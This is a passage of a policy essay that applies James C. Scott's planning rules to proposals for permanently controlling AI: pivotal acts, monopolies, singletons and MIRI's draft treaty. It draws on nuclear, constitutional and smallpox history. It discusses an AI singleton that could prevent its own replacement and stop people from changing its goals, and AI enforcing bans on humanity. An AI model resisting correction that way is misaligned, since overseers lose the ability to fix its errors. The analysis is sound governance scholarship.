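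Perhaps the biggest surprise is how uneven AI's abilities are. In 2026, AI solved famous open problems in mathematics. The same year, Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it forgot to order food on some days and bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Ngo argues that AI is far more uneven than any leader of the AI safety community expected, so people who give a date for AGI may be confused about what they are predicting. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, expects the unevenness to continue.

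One of Ngo's critics replied that the remaining weaknesses may not matter, since chimpanzees may be better than people at judging the distance between branches, but this hasn't helped them resist human power. Even if the critic is right about the end result, anyone drafting a treaty still has to decide where the restrictions begin. Restrictions that began at AGI would come too late for a model that could break into computers but not run a café. MAGIC would exempt narrow AI, but it is hard to say whether such a model is narrow.

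### A settlement from 2015 or 2020

In 2015, the AI systems that attracted the most attention recognized images or learned to play video games. If governments had permanently settled the control of AI that year, officials might well have inspected the game-playing systems and ignored programs that predicted the next word of a text, which became the basis of today's leading models.

A 2020 treaty that named the companies to watch would have left out Anthropic, founded in 2021, and Moonshot, founded in 2023. Even rules written in 2024 could soon have been out of date. Until early 2025, according to Lambert, the open models compared with the best closed ones almost always came from Meta, an American company. A year later they all came from China, so a plan to control open models by regulating Meta would have missed them.

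The timing would have been wrong too. Ngo recalls that around 2018 several researchers, including Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, predicted that AGI would probably exist by now. A reader asked for their exact words, because a forecast that AGI by now was "quite plausible" would look much better today than a forecast that it was certain. Forecasters still change their minds quickly. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that one of its forecasters had moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, and two months later he compared their effect on his profession to an earthquake.

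An advocate of a permanent settlement could answer that these details don't matter if the ban is broad enough. A treaty that had stopped all substantial AI research in 2015 would have covered language models, new companies and open weights without mentioning any of them. A broad ban is indeed the best protection against surprises about how dangerous AI might be built. But it gives no protection if AI turns out to be safer or more useful than the settlement's founders feared, and to plan on surprises they would have to allow for that error too.

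### When the hurry comes from inside

A pivotal act aimed at chips could fail if chips stopped being the bottleneck. In 2025 a member of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about dangers from AI, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that Yudkowsky's example of destroying GPUs focuses too much on hardware. People would want to build new chips, and if nobody had explained the ban to them, they would rebel. An AI enforcing the ban would therefore have to suppress humanity forever. If it could do that, it would have countless other ways to prevent rival systems, so destroying the chips would be a minor part of the plan.

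A ban enforced on people would still work if the hardware changed, so it is more robust than a ban on chips. But it would require much greater power over everyone, and more would be lost if the ban turned out to be unnecessary. The post proposes instead that a powerful and safe AI should demonstrate what it can do, explain the danger, harm nobody and switch itself off. People could then choose their own regulations and change them as they learned more. This would make it easy to adjust to surprises, but it would not stop a developer who ignored the warning.

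The post was also overtaken by a surprise. It started from the impression that OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people and that new methods needing little computing power might take over. Wiblin observes that GPT-5 was in line with the existing trend. Within months AI agents had improved sharply, apparently because companies had used more data and computing power with familiar methods.

Even an act that worked as intended might gain little time. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* argues this from very favorable assumptions. In its scenario, a group of people have enhanced their own intelligence, generation by generation. They build a limited AI that permanently removes the threat from every rival project, runs their minds as software, keeps them sane and gives them unlimited time to work. A majority of the group can vote to launch a far more powerful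 AI that will shape the future, or to take away a member's vote.

The newest generation then discovers that the latest enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they may exclude it from all later decisions. Although the act has removed every outside reason to hurry, this generation now has its own reason to press for an early launch, with a goal for the AI that has been popular for years but that nobody has properly examined. Its members are the most capable minds in the group, so they may persuade the others.

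The group might be intelligent and still choose a bad goal, because giving an AI a goal and judging whether the goal is a good one are separate skills. The essay compares them to landing on the Moon and predicting how the landing would affect society. It also cites a prominent proposal in which an AI would act on the outcome of negotiations among delegates representing every human being. For years, no one noticed that this procedure would give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake.

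John Wentworth objected that, by definition, an act is pivotal only if it buys ample time. Others replied that the definition requires only much better odds, as in Yudkowsky's example of the fifty copied researchers. The more serious weakness is that the scenario is so specific. The essay concedes that each added detail makes the scenario less likely, and presents it as one illustration of a general problem.

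A simpler version of the problem involves no enhanced minds. Suppose a limited AI obeys a world electorate and will launch a more powerful system after a two-thirds vote. A group with 70 percent support that loses one percentage point a year has a little over three years before it falls below two-thirds. It may prefer to launch the system with a goal that nobody has fully tested rather than lose the chance to choose. This is ordinary political behavior, and it could occur as easily under a monopoly or a democratic singleton as after a pivotal act. A plan that assumes haste comes only from outside rivals protects against one listed risk but not this one.

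### A monopoly planned with its own failure in mind

The founders of a monopoly can do better if they assume that their institution may collapse. A group of American officials and experts did so in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, officially titled *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), is named after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal, who led its consultants. Acheson (1946) wrote in the accompanying letter that the committee was appointed on January 7, so the work took about ten weeks.

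The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and be the only body allowed to study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do everything else under license, including generating power with "denatured" fuel, which is hard to use in a bomb. The group expected the monopoly to produce about half of all atomic power and the other half to be open to competition, and it wanted to centralize only what security required.

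The group's plan depended on its stated belief that nobody could release atomic energy on a large scale without uranium. The group did not expect people to reproduce the Sun's fusion of light nuclei on Earth in the foreseeable future. It asked only that the arrangements work for "the next decade or two" and be flexible enough to change after that. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that if other materials became dangerous, adding them to a working system would be far easier than setting up the system had been.

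The first surprise would have come as early as 1952, when the United States tested a bomb that used fusion. The bomb needed a fission explosion to set it off, so controls on uranium would still have covered it, but the group could not have counted on that.

The report also gave the Authority a way to learn that it was wrong. An agency that only policed others would soon know too little to recognize a new danger, so the Authority would do its own research, including research on explosives. It would also keep reviewing the line between safe and dangerous activities, which "will not stay fixed". The report gave the example of denatured fuel, which future discoveries might make usable in bombs after all.

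The charter would spread mines, plants and stockpiles among countries to maintain a "strategic balance" in case the Authority or the United Nations broke down or one country seized the plants on its territory. The group did not think guards could stop a powerful host country, so it relied on other countries having similar plants within their own borders. A seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the country responsible would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. Small stockpiles of denatured material would help keep that period long.

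The balance would have existed only once the plan was in full operation. Until then, most of the facilities would have stayed in the United States. The report assured American readers that their country would be in a favorable position if the plan broke down during the transition, an assurance the Soviet Union had reason to notice. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal after the American representative, Bernard Baruch, amended it, so nobody learned whether the balance would have worked.

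The same design would protect an AI monopoly less well. Its members could divide the data centers among several countries, so that no country could get most of the computing power by seizing its local site. But a trained model is a file, and a government that seized a working copy could use it the same day instead of a year later. Giving every member a copy would remove that advantage but multiply the chances of theft. If each site had an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing its copy to thieves, the chance of at least one theft among ten sites would be almost 10 percent per year. MAGIC's single secure facility would make theft harder, but whoever captured it would have all of the project's models and computing power.

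One compromise would be to spread the chips across sites and encrypt the model so that no site could run it without keys held by several members. Whatever technical solution they choose, the founders can ask who would be ahead if their institution collapsed. A team that had carried out a pivotal act would struggle to give a reassuring answer, because its plan depends on one group having an overwhelming lead.

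### Would a superintelligent singleton cope better?

The best defense of a singleton is that Scott's evidence comes from human planners. A superintelligence could notice a drought or an epidemic sooner than any ministry, work out more of the consequences and change its plan within hours. Bostrom writes that some singletons would have the faults of a large bureaucracy, such as rigidity, lack of imagination and a tendency to micromanage, but he warns against assuming that all would.

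The reply is convincing for surprises about facts. Suppose a singleton has the goal of protecting people's health and a new disease appears. Everything it learns about the disease helps it pursue that goal, so greater intelligence makes it safer. A human world government would lack this advantage, since its officials would be as fallible as the planners Scott studied.

Skill at handling surprises doesn't correct an error in the goal itself. A gardener told to keep a lawn green can learn to cope with drought, pests and poor soil, but if the family really wanted a meadow, more skill will only produce a better lawn. Even the internal diversity that Bostrom has in mind would help a superintelligent singleton find better ways to pursue the goals it already had, without testing those goals.

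Some factual surprises also reveal a gap in the singleton's goals. If researchers discovered that certain computer programs can suffer, a singleton told to protect all persons would have to decide whether the programs were persons. Its makers might never have considered the question, and knowing more about the programs might not settle what the makers would have wanted.

The makers could tell the singleton to ask people in such cases and to accept correction. If that instruction had no errors, the singleton could then respond to errors in its goals as well as to new facts. Without the instruction, a singleton that was good at dealing with surprises would be just as good at stopping people who unexpectedly wanted to change its goals.

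## Plan on human inventiveness: who may improve the settlement later?

A singleton that accepts correction is useful only if somebody knows what to correct. Scott's last rule is to expect that people who join a project later will know this. They need not be cleverer than the founders, because they will have seen the plan in operation, while the founders had to write it before it was tried.

Software designers sometimes say that users are always right about a problem but almost always wrong about how to solve it. Even if that is true of AI controls, whoever runs the controls will need to hear from the people living under them. Applying Scott's rule to a permanent settlement therefore means finding out who could report a fault and who could then change the design.

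### How improvisers kept bad plans going and helped end them

The two East German factories in Scott's account had to meet production quotas with old machines and poor materials, and bonuses depended on success. Each factory had a fixer, who repaired machines, stretched materials and disguised flaws in the products, and a trader, who bartered goods that the factory had stocked up on with its own funds. When a missing valve threatened the quota, the trader loaded a small Trabant car and set off to find one. Scott judges that each factory's survival depended more on its fixer and its trader than on any other employee.

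Scott thinks every planned order relies on informal practices that it cannot create. The traders who improvised made the plan workable without improving it, which probably helped it last. If they had failed more often, the planners might have had to face the shortages sooner.

The grudging work of Soviet collective farmers also helped to end the plan, but only after about sixty years. When collectivization began in 1930, they resisted it with determination and even rebelled. After the state crushed their resistance, the survivors complied outwardly, met the minimum quotas and looked after their own survival.

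A government can make better use of the same talent. In Meiji Japan, three-person technical teams began by studying farmers' innovations and then took them to the laboratory to perfect them, so the farmers' discoveries became part of the official method rather than a way around it.

### Does the institution enlarge people's skills?

Scott proposes judging any planned form of social life by how far it promises to increase the skills, knowledge and responsibility of the people in it. Language is his best model because it has a lasting structure within which every speaker can improvise. He argues that common law has lasted because it is a set of procedures for adapting broad principles to new circumstances and is never declared finished. He also thinks democracy is based on the assumption that citizens' practical knowledge should keep changing the laws.

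Scott applies the same idea to war memorials. Visitors to the Vietnam Memorial in Washington touch the names on the wall, make rubbings of them and leave poems or a winning poker hand, so they help give the memorial its meaning. The statue of marines raising the flag on Iwo Jima has a fixed message that visitors can only receive.

Scott makes an exception for institutions whose purpose is narrow, simple and unchanging. He accepts that fixed routines may be adequate for them, and even the most efficient in the short run. The routines of an AI settlement could not stay fixed, because enforcers would have to redraw the rules whenever chips or algorithms changed. An advocate therefore could not claim the exception just because preventing a dangerous superintelligence is a narrow purpose.

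A detailed draft treaty from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky helped found, gives an idea of how a ban would do on Scott's test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress toward superintelligence everywhere. Such a ban is stricter than an AI monopoly, since at first nobody could build the most advanced systems, but a monopoly would need similar rules for outsiders.

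Under the draft, members may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and larger training runs may use only methods on an approved list. These rules would erode the skills of the people best placed to improve the treaty later. After thirty years, few of them would have built an advanced system. But researchers could ask the treaty's research division to change its restrictions, and developers could go on inventing AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. The draft fails Scott's test for general-purpose AI but does better for these specialised uses.

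### Why past recoveries are poor evidence

Scott writes that "given sufficient time and leeway", people's everyday practice will completely remake any high-modernist plan. This might reassure someone who fears a bad AI settlement, since people outlasted the collective farms and perhaps would outlast such a settlement too.

But this is reassuring only if people have the leeway to work around a plan. Soviet farmers could work badly because the state needed their grain and had nobody else to grow it. The East German trader could barter because nobody stopped the Trabant. Scott observes that the great schemes usually did the most damage where an authoritarian state could "nullify resistance and push ahead".

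A permanent settlement might leave no leeway. A singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy, and Forethought expects advanced technology to let leaders prevent rebellion unless somebody deliberately limits that ability. If so, past recoveries from bad plans are no evidence that people would recover from a bad permanent settlement, because those recoveries all happened under governments that were unable to stop them. Scott does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his condition.

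An example with invented numbers shows how much leeway matters. If popular resistance has a 2 percent chance per year of forcing the correction of a bad plan, the plan has an even chance of being corrected within about 34 years. If surveillance and robot labor cut the yearly chance to a thousandth of that, reaching an even chance takes nearly 35,000 years, and if they cut it to zero, resistance will never force a correction.

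The argument applies less to a settlement that leaves most of life alone. The members of an AI monopoly would keep their own workers, courts and armies, so a discontented government could withhold money or turn inspectors away. A singleton might also tolerate any improvisation that did not threaten it. People might then use their ingenuity to make a bad order bearable, as the fixers did, but could never end it that way.

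### Who could amend each settlement?

A team that carried out a pivotal act alone would be the only group able to amend the result. Yudkowsky's imaginary machines stop anyone from building a system with more than one GPU in a network. Suppose a hospital engineer finds that this limit rules out a useful scanner and works out a safe exception. The team would probably be among the last to learn of the problem. The engineer could only try to persuade them, and they might be in hiding and would have no duty to listen.

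In a monopoly or a coalition, who may improve the settlement later depends on the amendment clause. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is related to the later treaty by Scher and colleagues, but the two have opposite amendment rules. The amendment rule of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty, whose text is in Hansard (1963), the record of British parliamentary debates, falls between them.

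| Agreement | Who may propose an amendment | Who must accept it |
|---|---|---|
| *Tentative Draft* | Any member, but a third of the members must support considering it | Every member |
| 1963 test-ban treaty | Any member, and a third of the members can call a conference | A majority that includes all the original members |
| Scher and colleagues | The executive council, while other members may only recommend | Every council member, at first only the United States and China |

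Unanimity among many states is hard to reach. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members. If each of 191 states had an independent 1 percent chance of rejecting a good amendment, the amendment would pass only about 15 percent of the time. With two states, it would pass 98 percent of the time. The later draft is therefore much easier to adapt. However, a government such as Kenya's or Brazil's that discovered a fault could only send a recommendation, which the council need not adopt.

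Scher and colleagues think that requiring the council to agree protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax the limits. Both drafts make smaller changes easier. In an emergency, the director of the treaty's agency could alter the computing limits or the boundaries of restricted research at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Both drafts also require a review conference every three years.

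Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it, though they have adapted it through such conferences. Governments have amended the 1974 convention on safety at sea dozens of times. Most of its technical amendments take effect unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members that together have half of the world's merchant shipping. The *Tentative Draft* also treats silence as consent once its council has recommended a change, but a single objection within 90 days would block the change.

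The two AI drafts lend Scott's rule a little support, because the design changed considerably before any state could sign it. *Article VIII* of the earlier draft restricted all research into AI methods beyond machine learning. Scher and colleagues narrowed the restriction to research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, and they added the list of approved methods.

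Citizens of a democratic singleton could have the same power over its constitution as citizens of a country have over theirs. According to *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, national constitutions have lasted only 17 years on average since 1789, and flexible amendment rules help them endure. Norway's constitution has lasted since 1814. Norwegians must propose an amendment soon after one general election, and parliament can vote on it only after the next, which gives voters a say in between.

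Tom Ginsburg and James Melton credit this flexibility for the document's survival in *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014), a paper for the intergovernmental organization International IDEA. They argue that a constitution that is too rigid "will force its subjects to replace it", in a passage quoted by the news site The Local. But the United States Constitution, the oldest still in force, is notoriously hard to amend. Stable countries may also find it easier to keep any constitution, flexible or not.

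Founders who wanted a settlement to last could learn from Norway that people have less reason to overthrow a constitution they can adjust. A darker lesson is that rigidity shortens a constitution's life only if its subjects can replace it. A singleton that could prevent its own replacement would not need to be flexible to last, and it could preserve its founders' mistakes.

### Clauses and citizens that cannot change

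Some constitutions already put certain clauses beyond amendment, which protects whatever their drafters believed, right or wrong. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would remove the principles of human dignity and democracy, and many people would approve of that. In March 1861, the US Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the country abolished slavery by amendment in 1865.

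Even these clauses hold only while judges, officials and soldiers respect them. Germans may also replace the whole Basic Law, which lapses when the people freely adopt a new constitution. An AGI guarding a constitution could stop officials from disregarding it and the people from replacing it.

Forethought raises the possibility that rulers could design a population to approve of them. It expects that most future beings will probably be AI, with preferences that their makers choose, and that parents may become able to choose their children's preferences too. Rulers who designed such a population would not need to forbid amendments, because nobody would want to amend the constitution even if everyone had the right to.

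This could happen without a dictator if each generation designed the next to share its moral views. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because an older generation dies and a new one has better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, designing one's successors could stop it. Adults might also make their own opinions permanent. For example, Forethought imagines a political extremist who proves his loyalty by making his preference for his party impossible to change.

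Scott noticed a mild form of this in places such as asylums and workhouses, where monotony and control left inmates apathetic and without initiative. He argues that high-modernist plans tended to produce the kind of people the planners had assumed. Human resistance always kept this process incomplete, but designers of minds might be able to complete it.

Parents and schools have always tried to shape the young, but they often fail, and some of the people they fail to shape become reformers. Reliably designing citizens' opinions would prevent this. It would also make public approval worthless as evidence that the settlement serves citizens well, because they would approve of it either way. Scott's rule needs later participants who can notice what the founders missed, so an amendment clause is of little use if the founders have also chosen the voters' opinions.

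### When people use their ingenuity to evade a ban

Advocates of a total ban can agree with Scott that people are inventive but draw the opposite conclusion, because someone who could find a scarce valve in East Germany could probably find forbidden chips too.

Scher and colleagues make this argument about research. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leave those below 10²² unmonitored. If the trend continued, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen high-end chips, the most anyone could keep together without monitoring, cost around $500,000 in 2025 and could do that training in about a week.

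A single idea can match years of steady work. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of progress. They propose restricting research because they see no other way to keep the limits on hardware meaningful, though they concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations.

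The number of people to watch depends on how much skill it takes to evade the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, while millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If one in 100,000 of ten million people tried to break the ban, there would be a hundred attempts. Nearly all would fail with today's methods, but cheaper methods would make success more likely.

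Officials can be inventive too. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a scenario in which China signs an AI treaty and its regulators at first follow it. Under pressure from AI labs and local officials, they gradually adjust or sidestep the requirements. The regulators would be remaking the plan through practice, much as Scott describes, but the result could be a disaster if the treaty were necessary.

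Scott's wording helps somewhat to distinguish improvement from evasion, since he expects later participants to "improve on the design", which is more than getting around it. But he sympathizes with the farmers who evaded collectivization because he thinks collectivization was a terrible plan. Someone who considers an AI ban essential will not sympathize with a chip smuggler in the same way, and they cannot use the rule to decide which plans deserve obedience.

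It can still favor letting people challenge rules that they have to obey. A pilot who thinks a landing procedure is dangerous can report it and campaign to change it, but has to follow air traffic control in the meantime. The treaty by Scher and colleagues has some provisions of this kind. It protects whistleblowers and requires members to set up secure ways for researchers to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. It would be more open if a group of members, or a panel of independent scientists, could force the council to vote on a change.

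Such channels might reduce evasion by giving people with a reasonable complaint an alternative to cheating, but they would not stop someone who was determined to build a superintelligence. Criticism could even help that person, who could learn from a public report which methods inspectors cannot detect. Some of the debate would therefore have to be secret, which would favor insiders. That is a real drawback, but it is no reason to deny everyone outside the council a say in the rules. Scott's rule gives a reason to reject a ban whose enforcers treat every proposal to change it as an attempt to escape it, but no reason to tolerate unauthorized building if the advocates are right that one violation could be fatal.

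### Improvements by AI

Scott assumed that whoever improved a plan later would be human. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a board game people had played for more than two thousand years. Commentators at first thought one of its moves was a mistake, but AlphaGo won that game, and professionals later studied its play to improve their own. Scott expects later participants to contribute much like this, though here the newcomer was a machine. Now that AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics, the word "human" in his rule looks too narrow.

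AI could improve a settlement in a similar way, by searching for loopholes, predicting which restrictions would do needless harm and drafting amendments, but its work would be hard to check. Nobody can verify a proposal to relax AI controls the way mathematicians check a proof step by step, or the way Go players find out within hours whether an unusual move led to a win. The proposal's effects might take years to appear, and it might come from a system that the controls restrict.

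Scher and colleagues have a related doubt about using AI to figure out how to make AI safe. Early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to rely on. A cautious arrangement would let AI find faults and suggest remedies but leave the decisions to people. Those people would need enough expertise to judge the suggestions, which is another reason to worry about a treaty that forbids teaching.

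The AGI-enforced constitution would use machine intelligence in nearly the opposite way, because its operators would regularly check the working systems against the original. If those systems concluded from fifty years of experience that the founders were wrong, the operators would treat this as a malfunction and reset them.

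## How binding the rules are: their evidence and the exception for imminent catastrophe

A pivotal act of the usual kind breaks all four of Scott's rules, and a monopoly or a singleton can break several. Advocates of these plans could reply that this proves little, because the rules come from a book about failed farms, villages and cities, while the plans are meant to prevent human extinction. Scott also allowed an exception when catastrophe seems imminent.

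### A book about failures

Scott chose cases that fit the subtitle of *Seeing Like a State*, *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, so the book is a poor guide to how often bold plans fail. Fifty disasters would be a rate of 5 percent if governments had attempted 1,000 bold schemes in the twentieth century, but 83 percent if they had attempted only 60. An author looking for disasters could write the same book in either case. Readers would also need to know how often cautious plans fail, since a reform that moves too slowly can leave people hungry too.

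This selection objection weakens one argument against confident advocates of a permanent AI settlement, namely that Scott's planners were also confident and were wrong. Scott probably would not have written about those planners if they had been right.

The economist Paul Seabright found a bias of this kind in Scott's storytelling. His review *The Aestheticising Vice* (1999) opens with a couple who bought a vineyard in the south of France in the early 1970s. They had never made wine, but two eminent professors told them that the site was ideal in theory and that science could substitute for tradition. They followed the advice, and a French guide compared their first declared vintage to one of the greatest wines of Bordeaux. Seabright reports that nobody who hears the beginning of the story expects it to end well. He thinks people like to see textbook knowledge proved wrong, until their children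 fall ill or they have to board an aeroplane.

Seabright accepts Scott's narrower claim that some planners failed because they assumed that whatever looked orderly would also work. He objects to the broader claim that every plan based on simplification will fail. If "fail" means that a plan achieves less than its keenest supporters hoped, almost everything fails. If it means that people would have been better off without the plan, Scott has to show this for each case, and Seabright complains that Scott mostly hints at it. For example, Scott never says whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. He also puts modern scientific agriculture, despite its remarkable achievements, on the same list as Soviet collectivization.

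The same ambiguity affects any judgment about AI. A monopoly that produced fewer new medicines than its founders had promised would be a disappointment, but to show that it was a mistake, a critic would have to argue that the world would have been better off without it, even counting the danger from whatever its rivals would have built.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander had similar doubts in 2017, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. James C. Scott admits that the old, lively cities were full of cholera and that scientific farming raised yields enormously, and Alexander finds it hard to see what is left of the case. His counterexample is the Meiji Restoration, which began in 1868. Japan's rulers tried to change almost everything at once, and he calls the result wildly successful. But he suspects that pace may explain much of the difference between Western and Tanzanian farming, which supports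 the first rule. Western farmers added new methods one at a time and saw how each worked, while Tanzania received the whole package at once.

Alexander also distinguishes fields in which people have built up practical knowledge over centuries from new ones, such as research on threats to humanity's survival. He points out that the new fields have no experienced practitioners for arrogant experts to push aside. He is right that nobody has mētis about superintelligence. But the planners have no experience with it either, and people know a great deal from practice about the governments, courts and armies that a permanent settlement would bind or replace.

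In 2021 Alexander returned to the subject in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, an Astral Codex Ten reply to the economist Glen Weyl. He listed projects that experts or officials had imposed from above, including compulsory vaccination, the desegregation of American schools and the interstate highways. Given these cases, he asked whether Scott's book shows that such schemes never work or is "a compendium of rare man-bites-dog style cases". He said he was insisting only that the question is hard, not defending rule by experts.

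### What the failures can still show

The economist Brad DeLong reads Scott as concluding that such schemes are "always overwhelmingly likely to fail", in a passage that appears in Crooked Timber's *DeLong, Scott and Hayek* (2007). This is a stronger claim than that certain schemes failed. If Scott has found the cause of failure, the selection objection loses much of its force, just as an engineer who understands why a bridge design collapses doesn't need to count the bridges. Scott proposes that central plans fail because they leave out practical knowledge on which the whole activity depends.

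That can't be a complete explanation, because vaccination campaigns ignored much local opinion and practice and still saved lives. Scott argues that a disaster also requires other elements, including an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. Alexander's successes mostly lack these. For example, tens of thousands of people attended rallies against compulsory smallpox vaccination in nineteenth-century England, and some American neighborhoods had enough political influence to make the government move its highways. Strange Loop Canon's *On Scott contra Weyl* also argues that Alexander's examples are badly chosen.

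A counterexample would be a scheme that had all of Scott's elements and still turned out well. Meiji Japan comes close, since its authoritarian government made bold changes in a hurry, but that government also paid attention to the people it governed. Its agricultural experts began by studying what farmers already did, and it cut its new land tax in 1877 after peasants rose against it.

In *some replies markets languages law* (Cato Unbound, 2010), a reply to critics, Scott called legibility morally neutral because its value depends on what people use it for. He was more concerned with coercion, which he treated as a matter of degree. Dutch officials in Batavia, now Jakarta, labeled certain residents "Chinese", although they did not describe themselves that way, and gave them a separate zone, courts and headmen. After about sixty years, the category had become a real identity. At the other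 extreme, grammarians try to control how people speak and usually fail. By this standard, a treaty that states join freely is less objectionable than a pivotal act carried out against everyone's will, even if both lead to the same ban.

The selection objection weakens predictions of failure more than it weakens the rules. Few houses burn down, but an architect still needs a good reason to leave out the fire exits. Scott's rules likewise limit the harm if a plan goes wrong, so they can be good advice even if most plans go right. The frequency of failure becomes important when following a rule means giving up a lot. Breaking a rule should therefore count heavily against a proposal if its advocates could have kept the rule with little sacrifice, and much less if keeping it would have left a grave danger in place.

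### Smallpox: a permanent goal and changing methods

Smallpox eradication is a hard case for Scott's rules because it was meant to be worldwide and permanent. According to *Smallpox* (Small, 2011), the disease killed more than half a billion people in a century. The World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate it in 1959, made limited progress, and intensified the effort in 1966. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

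The smallpox eradication campaign started with a standard plan to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in every country. In some places smallpox kept spreading among the unvaccinated. William Foege, an epidemiologist who worked on the campaign in West and Central Africa, admits that nobody knew at first how to eradicate the disease. Foege (1998) recounts in *Confronting emerging infections* that the campaign there had five years to end transmission in 20 countries. A year and a half in, it switched from mass vaccination to finding and containing outbreaks. It still reached zero cases on time and under budget.

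The campaign seems to have broken Scott's first rule in its goal but followed it in its method. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) reviewed 118 publications on the campaign and found that it was a collection of national programs, each solving its own problems in its own way. Foege described it as "20 programmes trying different things to more quickly discover truth". The World Health Organization (WHO) raised its vaccination target from 80 to 100 percent, then told countries to concentrate on places where the disease was spreading. Many resisted the new advice, so practice changed slowly even though the evidence was good.

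The campaign coped well with surprises, partly because its leaders were willing to break their own organization's rules. When WHO staff first tested vaccine from more than 40 countries, fewer than 10 percent of the samples were acceptable. They wrote simple production manuals and sent consultants to the laboratories, and by 1976 the figure was 96 percent. An emergency request from Uganda took five months to pass through a regional office, but by then the director, Donald Henderson, and his team had heard of the outbreak informally and dealt with it. In West Africa, the campaign also faced 23 changes of government in 18 participating countries within four years.

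Inventive people also improved the tools. *Smallpox Eradication* describes a two-pronged needle, adapted from a sewing-machine needle, that saved vaccine and that almost anyone could learn to use in minutes. The campaign followed Scott's fourth rule with its staff, but it sometimes broke the rule with the public by giving them much less say. An epidemiologist quoted by Cohen says that vaccinators in Bangladesh chased villagers who ran away and broke down the doors of those who hid.

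The smallpox eradication campaign also aimed for an irreversible result, although few would want smallpox back. Its side effects were modest. Once countries stopped vaccinating, more people were vulnerable to mpox, a related virus. Governments kept some of the parts, as Leopold advised, by storing vaccine and leaving samples of the virus in one American and one Russian laboratory. Those samples are useful for research but could also cause a new outbreak.

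Smallpox eradication is therefore good evidence that a permanent goal can be wise, especially if people can change how they pursue it, but it is weaker evidence for permanent power. Vaccinators who failed in one district could try again, but Yudkowsky thinks AI developers could not do so after a serious failure. The vaccinators could also stop once the last chain of infection ended, whereas a ban on AI would need enforcement for as long as people could rebuild the technology. Even smallpox now needs more guarding than it once did. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA.

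An advocate who relied on smallpox alone would also be choosing a case by its outcome, since smallpox is the only human disease anyone has eradicated. Earlier campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever and yaws failed, and so did a malaria campaign that began in 1955 with a plan for "total coverage" by insecticide spraying. Willingness to revise the plan may partly explain why the smallpox campaign succeeded, but it also had a vaccine that gave long-lasting protection, and the malaria campaign had nothing comparable.

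### The note on imminent catastrophe

Scott qualifies the reversibility rule in a two-sentence endnote, which begins, "Like all rules of thumb, this rule is not absolute." Planners could waive it, for example, "if catastrophe seems imminent and quick decisions are essential".

Because the note joins its two conditions with "and", a catastrophe qualifies only if it is imminent and people can't deal with it at an ordinary pace. The words "for example" help advocates of a permanent settlement, because they imply that there may be other grounds for an exception. "Could" is weaker than "should", so even when both conditions hold, the note permits an irreversible measure without recommending it.

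Scott attaches the note only to the reversibility rule. Its opening words imply that the other rules have exceptions too, but he doesn't say what they are. An emergency may leave no time for small steps, but it is a weaker excuse for ignoring surprises, which are common in emergencies, or for refusing to let other people improve the measure later.

Waiving a rule also does not abolish it. A hospital that waives its visiting hours for a dying patient's family still has visiting hours the next day. If planners waive reversibility to act quickly, the rule should apply again when they decide whether to keep the measure. Scott does not say this explicitly, but it is the natural meaning of "waive."

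The largest gap is that the catastrophe only has to "seem" imminent, and Scott doesn't say to whom. Suppose ten groups could each carry out a pivotal act, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that catastrophe is imminent. If any group may act on its own judgment, the chance of at least one needless act is 40 percent, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If six of the ten have to agree, the chance of a needless act is less than one in 300,000.

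Requiring agreement makes it harder to act when the danger is real. If each group had a 60 percent chance of recognizing a true emergency, at least one would almost certainly do so, but six or more would do so only 63 percent of the time. The groups would also share much of their evidence, so their mistakes would not be independent. Still, the example gives a strong reason not to let the people who would carry out an irreversible act decide alone whether it is necessary.

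### Is catastrophe imminent, and must the decision be quick?

No advocate of a permanent settlement seems to have cited Scott's note, but they could reason that a catastrophe from AI is imminent, that only a quick decision can avert it, and that this decision has to be permanent. On that reasoning, people may waive the reversibility rule and permanently decide who controls AI.

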